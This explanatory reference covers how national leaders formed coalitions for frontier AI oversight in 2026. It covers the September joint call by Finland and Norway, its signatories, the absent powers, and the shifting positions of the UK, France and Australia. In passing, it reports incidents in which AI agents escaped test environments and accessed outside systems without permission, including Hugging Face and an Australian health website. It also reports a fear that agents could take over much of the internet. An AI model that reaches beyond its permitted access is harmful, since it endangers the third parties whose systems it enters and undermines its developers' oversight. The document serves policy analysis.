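# How national leaders and governments form coalitions for frontier AI oversight

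## What is frontier AI oversight, and who speaks for a country on it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Oversight means rules and checks by someone other than the developer, from an outside test of a single model to standards that an international body sets for all of them. Governments have discussed oversight at summits since 2023. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for it in a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026, hereafter the September call). At its launch, 22 leaders and ministers signed the statement.

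A leading AI model of 2024 is ordinary two years later, so any rule for "frontier" AI needs a way to identify the current leaders. One way is to set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposed a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), which governments would raise once models above it had proved safe. A regulator can check this number before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough proxy for danger, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers an agreed response once a model reaches it. This is closer to what governments fear, but someone has to run the tests. The September call mentions capability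 thresholds but does not set any or define frontier AI.

### Forms of oversight

Proposals take seven common forms. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Voluntary company pledges. A company promises to test its models or share information, and it can take the promise back. A pledge amounts to oversight only if an outsider checks it. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework in which developers give the US government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing*.
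2. Transparency duties. The law obliges a developer to publish its safety rules and test results. Outsiders can then compare conduct with promises, but they cannot stop a release.
3. Mandatory testing before release. The developer must look for dangerous abilities before the public gets the model. Unless the rule says otherwise, the developer may mark its own work.
4. Independent evaluation. Outsiders do the testing, and its worth depends on how much they can see. The most demanding version on offer gives evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can examine how a company trains a model as well as the finished product.
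5. Incident reporting. A developer must tell an authority when something goes seriously wrong, and governments may pass the reports on to one another.
6. An international body. States create an institution to set standards and to help with verification, meaning ways for one party to confirm that another is keeping an agreement. Støre compared the body he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as A News reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).
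7. A binding treaty. States take on legal duties towards one another, possibly including limits on development. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed a treaty of the framework type, which usually fixes aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements.

This order is approximate. Incident reporting works only after the event, so a strict testing rule may prevent more harm than a reporting rule two places further down. Legal force also matters, because a testing duty backed by fines can constrain a company more than an international institution with no power to demand anything. White & Case, a law firm that tracks AI rules, notes that most of the European Union's AI Act applies directly in every member state, whereas the United Kingdom had at that stage declined to legislate and left the task to existing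 regulators.

The strongest forms of oversight also take the longest to set up. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch) reports that Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the September call for this reason. He said a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could already act against the leading companies under European law and existing laws on computer attacks. He is probably right that this would bring the quickest results over the next year or two. But it would not reach a developer who stayed outside both markets, which is the argument for also acting internationally.

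### Who can speak for a state

A head of state, such as a monarch or president, represents the country. A head of government, such as a prime minister, chancellor, or president with executive power, runs its government. In Kenya and South Africa, one president does both jobs. Most European countries separate them, and the head of government's signature is usually the better guide to policy there because that person directs the ministries that would carry it out. But Latvia joined the September call through its president, and Finland joined through both offices. Finland's president leads foreign policy together with the government, while the government alone handles domestic policy, so any testing requirement for companies in Finland would be the responsibility of Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government.

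A foreign minister speaks for the state abroad on almost any subject, and Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates endorsed the call at that rank. A technology minister speaks for the government within a portfolio and, unlike a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, has no standing power under international law to commit the state to a treaty. Norway's support for AI initiatives has come at different ranks. Its digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025), her ministry announced Norway's support for a French initiative on the energy use of AI. Nineteen months after the summit, the prime minister himself endorsed the September call.

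An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its findings may well shape what a minister says, but they become a national position only when someone with political authority adopts them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar distinction when he welcomed the September call. In his statement, printed by Asianet Newsable in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), he grouped safety institutes with company laboratories as "external experts" whom he wanted to advise a UN scientific panel.

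Guterres speaks for the UN, not for any state. Ursula von der Leyen signed the call as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Her signature did not make France a signatory, and Hindustan Times's *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) listed France among the absentees. Other prominent voices have no national mandate. On 3 September, the sponsors of US state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), but state legislators do not make American foreign policy. Two former heads of state backed an appeal for international "red lines" on AI in September 2025, as Transformer reported in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. Their support drew attention to the appeal but did not commit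 anyone in office to it.

### Statements, memoranda and treaties

A joint statement is a text that several governments endorse. It creates political expectations but no legal duty, so a government that ignores it risks embarrassment rather than a court case. The September call is a joint statement. As Hindustan Times pointed out, it does not create a UN agency or start compulsory global testing; governments would still have to negotiate both.

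A memorandum between agencies is a working arrangement. For example, two AI institutes might agree to exchange test results, evaluate a model together or lend each other staff. A memorandum normally covers only what the agencies can do with their existing powers and money, and either can usually withdraw. It can also begin without a parliamentary vote, so it is useful for technical work but doesn't reliably show what a president or prime minister would accept.

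A treaty binds the state under international law, so it still applies after the leader who signed it leaves office. Governments usually sign a treaty first and ratify it later, often after a parliamentary vote. If a state breaks it, the other parties have a legal claim. A treaty normally affects a company only once a national law or regulator turns the state's duty into a duty on the company.

### A scale for public statements

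Leaders use "oversight", "control" and "guardrails" for very different things. To make their statements comparable, this reference grades them on a scale of its own, which no government or institute uses:

| Support level | What the statement does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Opposes oversight |
| 1 | Names the risk |
| 2 | Backs voluntary measures |
| 3 | Backs mandatory testing |
| 4 | Backs an international body |
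| 5 | Backs a binding treaty or limits on development |

Each grade applies to a statement, not to the person who made it, and is based on the strongest measure in the text. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a level 1 statement on Facebook on 22 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. "But as AI becomes more powerful, we must also guard against the risks," he wrote. He added that safeguards would require international cooperation, but he named no measure in those remarks.

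Singapore reaches level 4 because Wong had also signed the September call, which asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification", among other tasks. "Explore" is cautious, so the sentence only just qualifies for that level. Even so, anyone who had read only the Facebook remarks would place Singapore three levels too low. The scale records what a leader has endorsed in public and cannot measure how sincere the endorsement is.

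### Why leaders took it up in 2026

The immediate background was a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) accessed outside computer systems without permission during tests. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible, as Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The models had left a closed environment during an evaluation of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its models, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

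OpenAI soon found three more incidents. On 30 July Anthropic said that three versions of its model Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet. Meta also disclosed a case. The public learned of these events from the companies involved, which chose how much to disclose.

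On 28 July, between the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 within another day. The employees argued that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's understanding of them, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of that work. They wanted the world to be able to slow down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

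The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but they agreed on less than their signatures suggest. The Decoder reported some of their personal comments in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before Washington stepped in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, though he said that his company had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

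Amodei went further on the weekend of 12–13 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' abilities, and gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a group of agents attacking targets that nobody had assigned to them. Within six to twelve months, he feared, a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

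- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and he asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

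In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a halt to training infeasible and undesirable, and outlined legislation that would include audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that the industry should police itself at all, and observed that the company asking for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection is to who controls the pace, so if anything it strengthens the case for involving governments, whose participation two of Amodei's three steps need anyway.

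Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the initiative was a response to concerns from representatives of AI companies, A News reported. The text of the September call also cites the incidents, and one passage closely resembles the employees' July statement. The employees had written that "to realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large" might need the option to buy time, address emerging risks and strengthen oversight. The leaders' sentence opens in nearly the same way, but it ends with "must act now" and omits the phrase about buying time. The similarity does not prove that the drafters used the July statement. The omission is consistent with The Straits Times' observation that the call stops short of suggesting a slowdown.

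## What did the leaders' call of September 2026 ask for, and who signed it?

The September call took about a week to put together. Støre and Stubb agreed to lead it at a European leaders' dinner on the Arctic in Rovaniemi, Finland, then telephoned governments around the world, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). Støre was already making the case in public. He told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September. Støre recalled that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes of hearing from him, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relayed reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

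The call is short, probably because it was put together quickly. The text on the Finnish president's website has about 240 words before the list of names, and much of it is general enough for a government to accept without long consultations at home.

### The risk, and the condition about access

The leaders begin by describing the benefits of AI for people's lives, science and their economies. They then write that the rapid development of frontier models poses serious risks to safety and security "if not appropriately managed". Because of that condition, a government that thinks the risks are manageable can agree with the sentence as readily as one that is alarmed.

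The leaders cite incidents like those of July as evidence but name no company. They also mention warnings from scientists and executives that AI development could outpace the ability to manage its risks, but don't say whether they agree.

The joint text leaves out the gravest warnings about AI. Two weeks before the launch, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had said that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, had put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent, The Straits Times reported. Stubb's office went a little further in its own announcement, which the other signatories did not have to endorse. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) cited Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity, alongside the climate and inequality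 crises.

Two sentences in the call use "must" without qualification, but neither assigns anyone a task. One states that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and the other that people must develop and use it in line with international law.

The leaders say that stronger oversight should not widen "the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Countries that depend on models built elsewhere have a practical reason to want this condition, because a strict testing regime could delay or limit access to the best models, and would probably affect countries with their own laboratories least. But the leaders make nobody responsible for meeting the condition. Their second request comes closest to addressing it, by asking for access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation" across all regions. A country could receive all of that help and still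 be unable to afford the models it evaluates.

### The request to companies

The leaders want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It is unclear what "mandatory", the strongest word in the document, means here. A law or regulator normally imposes such a duty, but the leaders want companies to write the protocols themselves and do not ask any government to legislate. On a strict reading, a company could comply by adopting an internal rule to test every model before release.

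The request has been described both as a call for binding rules and as something closer to self-regulation. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged "binding safety measures". Støre's explanation was closer to self-regulation. According to Digi.no, he told NTB that companies must take responsibility, have routines for internal control and inspection, and have a way to stop dangerous development and raise the alarm. The joint text does not mention stopping development. His digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said on the same day that AI needed stronger regulation, according to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*. The request belongs at level 3 on the support scale because the leaders explicitly endorse mandatory testing but have not agreed on who would impose it.

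Requiring more "pre-deployment" testing, meaning tests before customers receive the model, does not by itself make the testing safe. The July breaches happened while companies were running tests. Independent evaluators might notice a badly isolated test environment, but only if they can examine how a company works as well as the model it hands over.

How far they could do so depends on two loose terms in the leaders' request for "qualified" evaluators with "sufficient" access. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* connected this request with Amodei's proposal of employee-like access, but the leaders' wording is weaker. A company could claim to have met the request by letting an outside team question a finished model for a few days, and no one has the job of deciding whether that claim is right.

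### The requests to governments and to the UN

Second, the leaders ask governments and regional organisations, such as the EU, to "further develop and coordinate" common standards and to share reports of serious safety incidents. The word "further" implies that suitable standards already exist in some form.

The leaders do not ask companies to report incidents to governments, so a government may have no reports to share unless its national law requires companies to report. This gap matters because in July the public depended on the companies for what it knew. The leaders also do not define a "serious" incident.

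The leaders use their firmest verb in this part, "ensure", for all regions' access to scientific capacity and evaluation. Ensuring that access would be expensive, and the leaders offer no money for it. Some of the work is under way. Singapore's AI Safety Institute helps to develop evaluation tools and common practices, CNA reported, and the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, responded to the call by saying that practical work must back up international cooperation.

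Third, the signatories ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore" the international institution, which would also bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Governments could explore the idea for years and then reject it, and an institution can "enable" verification without carrying out any inspections.

The caution seems deliberate. Stubb said that he and Støre personally preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to keep options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relayed his interview with Politico, presents this remark as a reference to Trump's dislike of the UN. Stubb was firmer in the announcement by the President of the Republic of Finland, where he encouraged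 UN members to act so that such bodies would exist.

Some press reports overstated the third request. cash.ch described an institution that would set binding standards, but the leaders do not use the word "binding". According to a summary that NTB supplied to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, the institution would summon states that crossed the agreed limits, which suggests a body that calls governments to account. In the original, the thresholds apply to the abilities of AI models, and the states meet to discuss what to do.

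The leaders asked the most of the companies, none of which signed, and the least of UN member states, which include every signatory except von der Leyen's Commission. A sceptic could fairly conclude that the leaders were more lenient with themselves than with the companies. In their defence, the companies hold the models, and 20 governments cannot commit the other 173 UN members. But the leaders could have promised to act at home, such as by requiring the tests in their own markets, and the text contains no such promise.

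### What the leaders left out

The leaders do not define frontier AI or set thresholds, so a company can dispute whether the requests apply to its model. They also set no deadline, so there is no date by which a signatory will clearly have failed to deliver. They provide for no budget, secretariat or penalty, and set no date for a further meeting, although Støre and Stubb convened one on 28 October.

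The most conspicuous omission was a pause, since several heads of AI companies had called for slower development earlier that month. The two initiators, Stubb and Støre, spoke about pace slightly differently. In the version of his statement released by the Norwegian government, Stubb named three options, to compete, cooperate or slow development down, and chose cooperation. (In the Finnish version, the third option is to withdraw.) Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control, which implies slowing down if they cannot. The joint text is compatible with both positions because it makes no demand about pace.

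The leaders also do not name any dangers beyond unauthorised access to computer systems. They do not mention biological weapons, disinformation or military AI, which left room for governments to bring their own concerns. At the October meeting, Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, spoke about disinformation and cyber threats, and his ministry added military uses of AI, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate* reported that Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, whose country was then under a large cyberattack, spoke about access to tools and expertise for cyber defence. Leaving the dangers open helps to recruit governments, but it will be harder to do once they have to decide what a test should look for.

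### The original signatories

The 22 people who endorsed the text at its launch held the following offices:

| Office | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| President of a country | Alexander Stubb (Finland), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), William Ruto (Kenya), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) | 6 |
| Prime minister or chancellor | Anthony Albanese (Australia), Mark Carney (Canada), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Petteri Orpo (Finland), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Pedro Sánchez (Spain) | 12 |
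| Foreign minister | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates, also deputy prime minister) | 3 |
| President of the European Commission | Ursula von der Leyen | 1 |

The first two rows contain 18 heads of state or government from 17 countries, because Finland appears twice. The foreign ministers add three countries, for a total of 20. The Finnish president's website gives the same total, which also matches The Straits Times' count of Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries.

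Other outlets gave different totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. Unless another country had joined overnight, someone most likely subtracted von der Leyen from the 22 names and assumed the other 21 each represented a different country. DCNews reported 22 states, which counts every name as a country, including that of the Commission's president. The Straits Times counted correctly but called Singapore the only Asian country involved, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are also in Asia.

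The signatories are spread widely but unevenly across the world. Eleven of the 20 countries are European, not counting Türkiye and Kazakhstan, and eight of those 11 are among the EU's 27 members. Every Nordic country except Sweden signed. Two signatories are African and none are Latin American. Canada and Germany were the only members of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, to sign as countries. Australia, South Africa and Türkiye also signed from the wider G20.

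The Wall Street Journal observed, according to reporter.gr, that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards are mainly consumers of AI, while the leading companies are based elsewhere. This limits what the signatories can order a developer to do. They still matter, since Germany, Canada and Australia are sizeable markets and the Commission helps enforce the EU's AI rules.

### Who was absent at launch

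The Jakarta Post listed six major powers that had not signed: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. DCNews added Italy and Poland. Russia was not among the signatories either, so the call launched without the signature of any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

The United States and China did not sign, and the document does not explain their absence, as elbalad.news' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* pointed out. Only the United States gave anything like a public explanation. Two days before the launch, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, and the day after it he told the UN that his country would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI.

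Britain and France were pursuing efforts of their own. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. Britain may have declined to join the call so that it could pursue that agreement freely, though Burnham did not give this as a reason. Britain still cooperated with Norway, one of the call's initiators. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* of 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer work on testing and evaluation between the UK AI Security Institute and a Norwegian body, AI Norway. They also agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce international cooperation.

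France's absence on 21 September should not be taken as opposition to oversight. According to reporter.gr, President Emmanuel Macron was discussing AI regulation with Carney around the time Carney agreed to join. Macron's government had also asked the Security Council to take up AI and security, and Støre said that the G7, under French leadership, was working on ideas for next steps. The launch reports by The Jakarta Post and Stanciuc gave no reason from Japan or India, so those two countries' absence is harder to interpret.

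### Later endorsements

The leaders left the statement open for others to join. By 28 October, more than 30 states and the European Commission had endorsed it, Deschide.md reported. If that is right, at least 11 countries joined in just over five weeks, increasing the number of states by about half. Deschide.md did not name the states, so its report does not show whether any of the absent powers had joined or when each new endorsement came.

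The total also needs some caution because it is similar to the number of countries at the online meeting on 28 October, and someone may have counted participants as supporters. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, but a government can attend such a meeting to learn what the others want. Neculăescu wrote that he had represented Romania at the meeting and that AI was now "a core foreign policy and security issue". He offered Romanian expertise for work on common standards, but his message did not mention endorsing the text.

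### Reception

Guterres welcomed the call on the day of its launch and supported the third request almost word for word. Digi.no reported that Støre had spoken to him two days earlier and already had his approval. In the same statement, Guterres welcomed the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, which suggests that he sees the panel as one of the "existing international mechanisms" governments could build on. His backing gives the proposal a hearing at the UN, but only the member states can create an institution and pay for it.

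The White House opposed the general idea. Two days after the launch, Trump's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a UN audience that AI's rapid advance did not justify constraining it with new structures of global governance, reporter.gr reported. The outlet added that many analysts thought a global standards body would have little effect without American and Chinese support. On launch day, Støre had acknowledged that the way forward depended heavily on both countries, but he argued that their governments were themselves deeply uneasy about AI's destructive potential and that one could not begin by giving up.

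AlgorithmWatch, by contrast, criticized the call as too timid. Spielkamp objected to the time a worldwide agreement would take and argued that governments were losing control of the companies rather than the technology. He told cash.ch that prison sentences for chief executives, or fines in the billions, would soon end the companies' irresponsible conduct. He may overrate what punishment can achieve, since the companies attributed some of the July breaches to mistakes in setting up tests, and the threat of prison could make executives less willing to disclose such mistakes. But he is right that the leaders set no consequences for ignoring their call.

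Norway's NRK asked Micaelsen what a call like this changes. He agreed that the question was fair and said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had while frontier research was concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. He gave a reason for trying but did not say what the call would change.

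## How have leaders outside the United States and China changed their positions since 2023?

Leaders had accepted well before the September call that frontier AI could be dangerous. At the first AI safety summit, in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to Business MK's *AI Safety Summit*. Since then, leaders have differed mainly over what to do about it. Australia has moved furthest, from voluntary standards to a planned regulator. Britain's warnings have become much graver, but its prime minister still relies on companies to cooperate.

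### United Kingdom

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, wanted to test models first and legislate later. At the end of the summit, he announced a non-binding agreement with technology companies to vet models before release. The Independent's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* reported his argument that legislation takes time and that a government must know exactly what it is legislating for, which Britain's new safety institute would help it learn. But he accepted that "binding requirements will likely be necessary". His agreement was at level 2 on the support scale, and he expected Britain to reach level 3 eventually.

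Labour promised to go further in its 2024 election manifesto, which offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This is closest to level 3. Keir Starmer won that election, but LabourList's opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) said his government had not introduced a bill more than a year later, and blamed competing priorities. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians urged Starmer to tighten the rules and resist American pressure, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The technology department replied that AI was already regulated.

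Starmer's government had also refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*, 61 states signed it, including France, Germany, India and China. The refusal is weak evidence about Starmer's view of frontier oversight, because a government could just as easily refuse such a text for being too weak as for being too strong. The signatories' stated priority was open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and safe AI, which is no higher than level 1.

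Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. At the UN in September, he presented Britain as an "honest broker" and said he wanted a "sweet spot" between being a doom-monger and embracing AI without more guardrails. He also said he would want to assure Trump of this approach, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. He named the risk, but his remarks rate no higher than level 1.

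Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, offered one reason why Burnham had not signed the September call. He wrote that the government would want to stay aligned with Washington, partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Jones thought Britain should sign anyway and then negotiate an agreement with the United States on how to apply the call. He noted that both countries already tested models before release, although companies took part voluntarily.

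By 30 November Burnham was much more alarmed. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he told a committee of MPs the world was at a "tipping point" because AI that builds better AI without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The AI Security Institute had advised him that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to control them, though it was not certain. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported his warning that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027, where he hoped for an agreement, would be too slow.

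His requests were milder than the warning. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. He asked companies for transparency and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He did not propose a legal duty to accept that help, so his statement belongs at level 2, the same as Sunak's three years earlier. It would rise to level 5 if the agreement he wants turned out to be a binding treaty, but he did not specify whether it should be legally binding.

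### France

Emmanuel Macron was already defending regulation in 2025. At the Paris summit, shortly after the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised excessive regulation, Macron replied that AI needed rules to move forward, tv3.lt reported. He also wanted further work on international governance. His argument was as much about progress as safety, and he did not name a measure, so his position belongs at level 1.

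Macron became more specific in June 2026, when he hosted the G7 summit at Evian. Days earlier, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company had taken the models offline to comply. Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Associated Press' *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He urged democracies to regulate advanced AI together, starting with cooperation between their agencies. He also promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. His most specific proposal was agency cooperation, which places him at level 2.

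Macron did not sign the September call, although he argued at the UN that week for quick action. AAP's *'Wait and see': PM unfazed by Trump call to let AI rip* reported that he did not want governments to repeat the mistakes they had made with social networks. On 9 November, he brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers and launched his own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety.

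The Paris Call is separate from the September call, and signing it does not mean endorsing the latter. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). All of them except France had already signed the September call, so they evidently did not see the two as rivals. Macron listed three priorities in a post quoted by NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026): independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

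Macron obtained the companies' signatures, which Støre and Stubb had not. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the seven companies involved, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Developers agreed to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. But the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, so the commitments are voluntary and remain at level 2. This may be why companies were willing to sign.

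### Australia

Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister since 2022, has changed his position more than any other leader discussed here. In 2025 his government dropped plans for a dedicated AI law and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. That December it launched a National AI Plan, which aimed to attract investment while providing safeguards, RNZ's *Australia rolls out National Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025) reported. Albanese was still at level 2 in April 2026. That month Anthropic signed a memorandum with his government, promising to share findings about AI's risks and take part in safety evaluations, according to Michael West Media's *‘Better world’: inside Australia’s pact with AI giant* (2026).

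On 15 July Albanese announced national standards for AI, which he described as mandatory. The duties he set out mainly concerned data centres (their location, power and water) and the rights of artists whose work AI companies use for training. He did not propose tests for frontier models. *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026) mentions extremist propaganda and disinformation, which puts the speech at level 1 on frontier oversight despite the binding rules on other subjects. He also ruled out an attempt to "press pause" on AI, saying it would cut Australia off from the benefits and leave it exposed to risks from elsewhere.

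His main worry was dependence. He argued that without national rules, Australia would be "subcontracting our sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". The broadcaster ABC asked him why Australia was not paying for its own computing capacity, as Canada and Britain were. He said that private investors would provide most of it and that Australian rules would secure sovereignty, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Television interview*. That answer is debatable, because rules can govern a data centre in Australia but cannot oblige a foreign government to let Australians use a model.

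On 20 September, during a visit to Apple's headquarters in California, Albanese proposed that the United States and China reach an agreement on AI similar to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Báo Thanh Hóa's *Thủ tướng Australia kêu gọi Mỹ* reported. He called for a discussion of a global framework for deploying AI, because the technology was moving quickly and people had to stay in control. This was a change from July 2025, when he neither embraced nor rejected a Chinese offer to cooperate on AI, according to Olbrycht-Palmer's *PM unclear on Chinese AI offer amid Trump turbulence*.

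The treaty he chose as a model is legally binding, so the proposal is at level 5. The treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, while the others promise not to acquire them and receive access to peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors check that these other states do not use nuclear material for weapons. Under a close copy of this arrangement, the United States and China would keep frontier AI and all other countries would agree to give up building it. That would be hard to reconcile with Albanese's July speech, in which he said he wanted global firms to develop AI in Australia.

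However, Albanese did not propose such a bargain. He said of the United States and China that "they're the big two giants here" and that both had to be part of any solution (Johnson, 2026, *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race*). He did not say what the two countries would have to promise or how anyone would check. His proposal is therefore better evidence of how much he wanted a binding agreement than of what the agreement would contain.

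The next day he signed the September call, at level 4. At the UN he was blunter than the joint text about the risks, naming biological weapons and "the loss of control of AI systems themselves", AAP reported. Australia wants a seat on the Security Council in 2029 and 2030, and Albanese was using his record on social media and AI in its campaign, according to AAP's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026). The campaign gave him a diplomatic reason to sign that many other leaders lacked, though that does not make his support insincere.

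On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly, or face penalties. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* described the plan as a response to an OpenAI agent entering an Australian government health website on 18 June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Albanese said the direct effects had been minor but the incident was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

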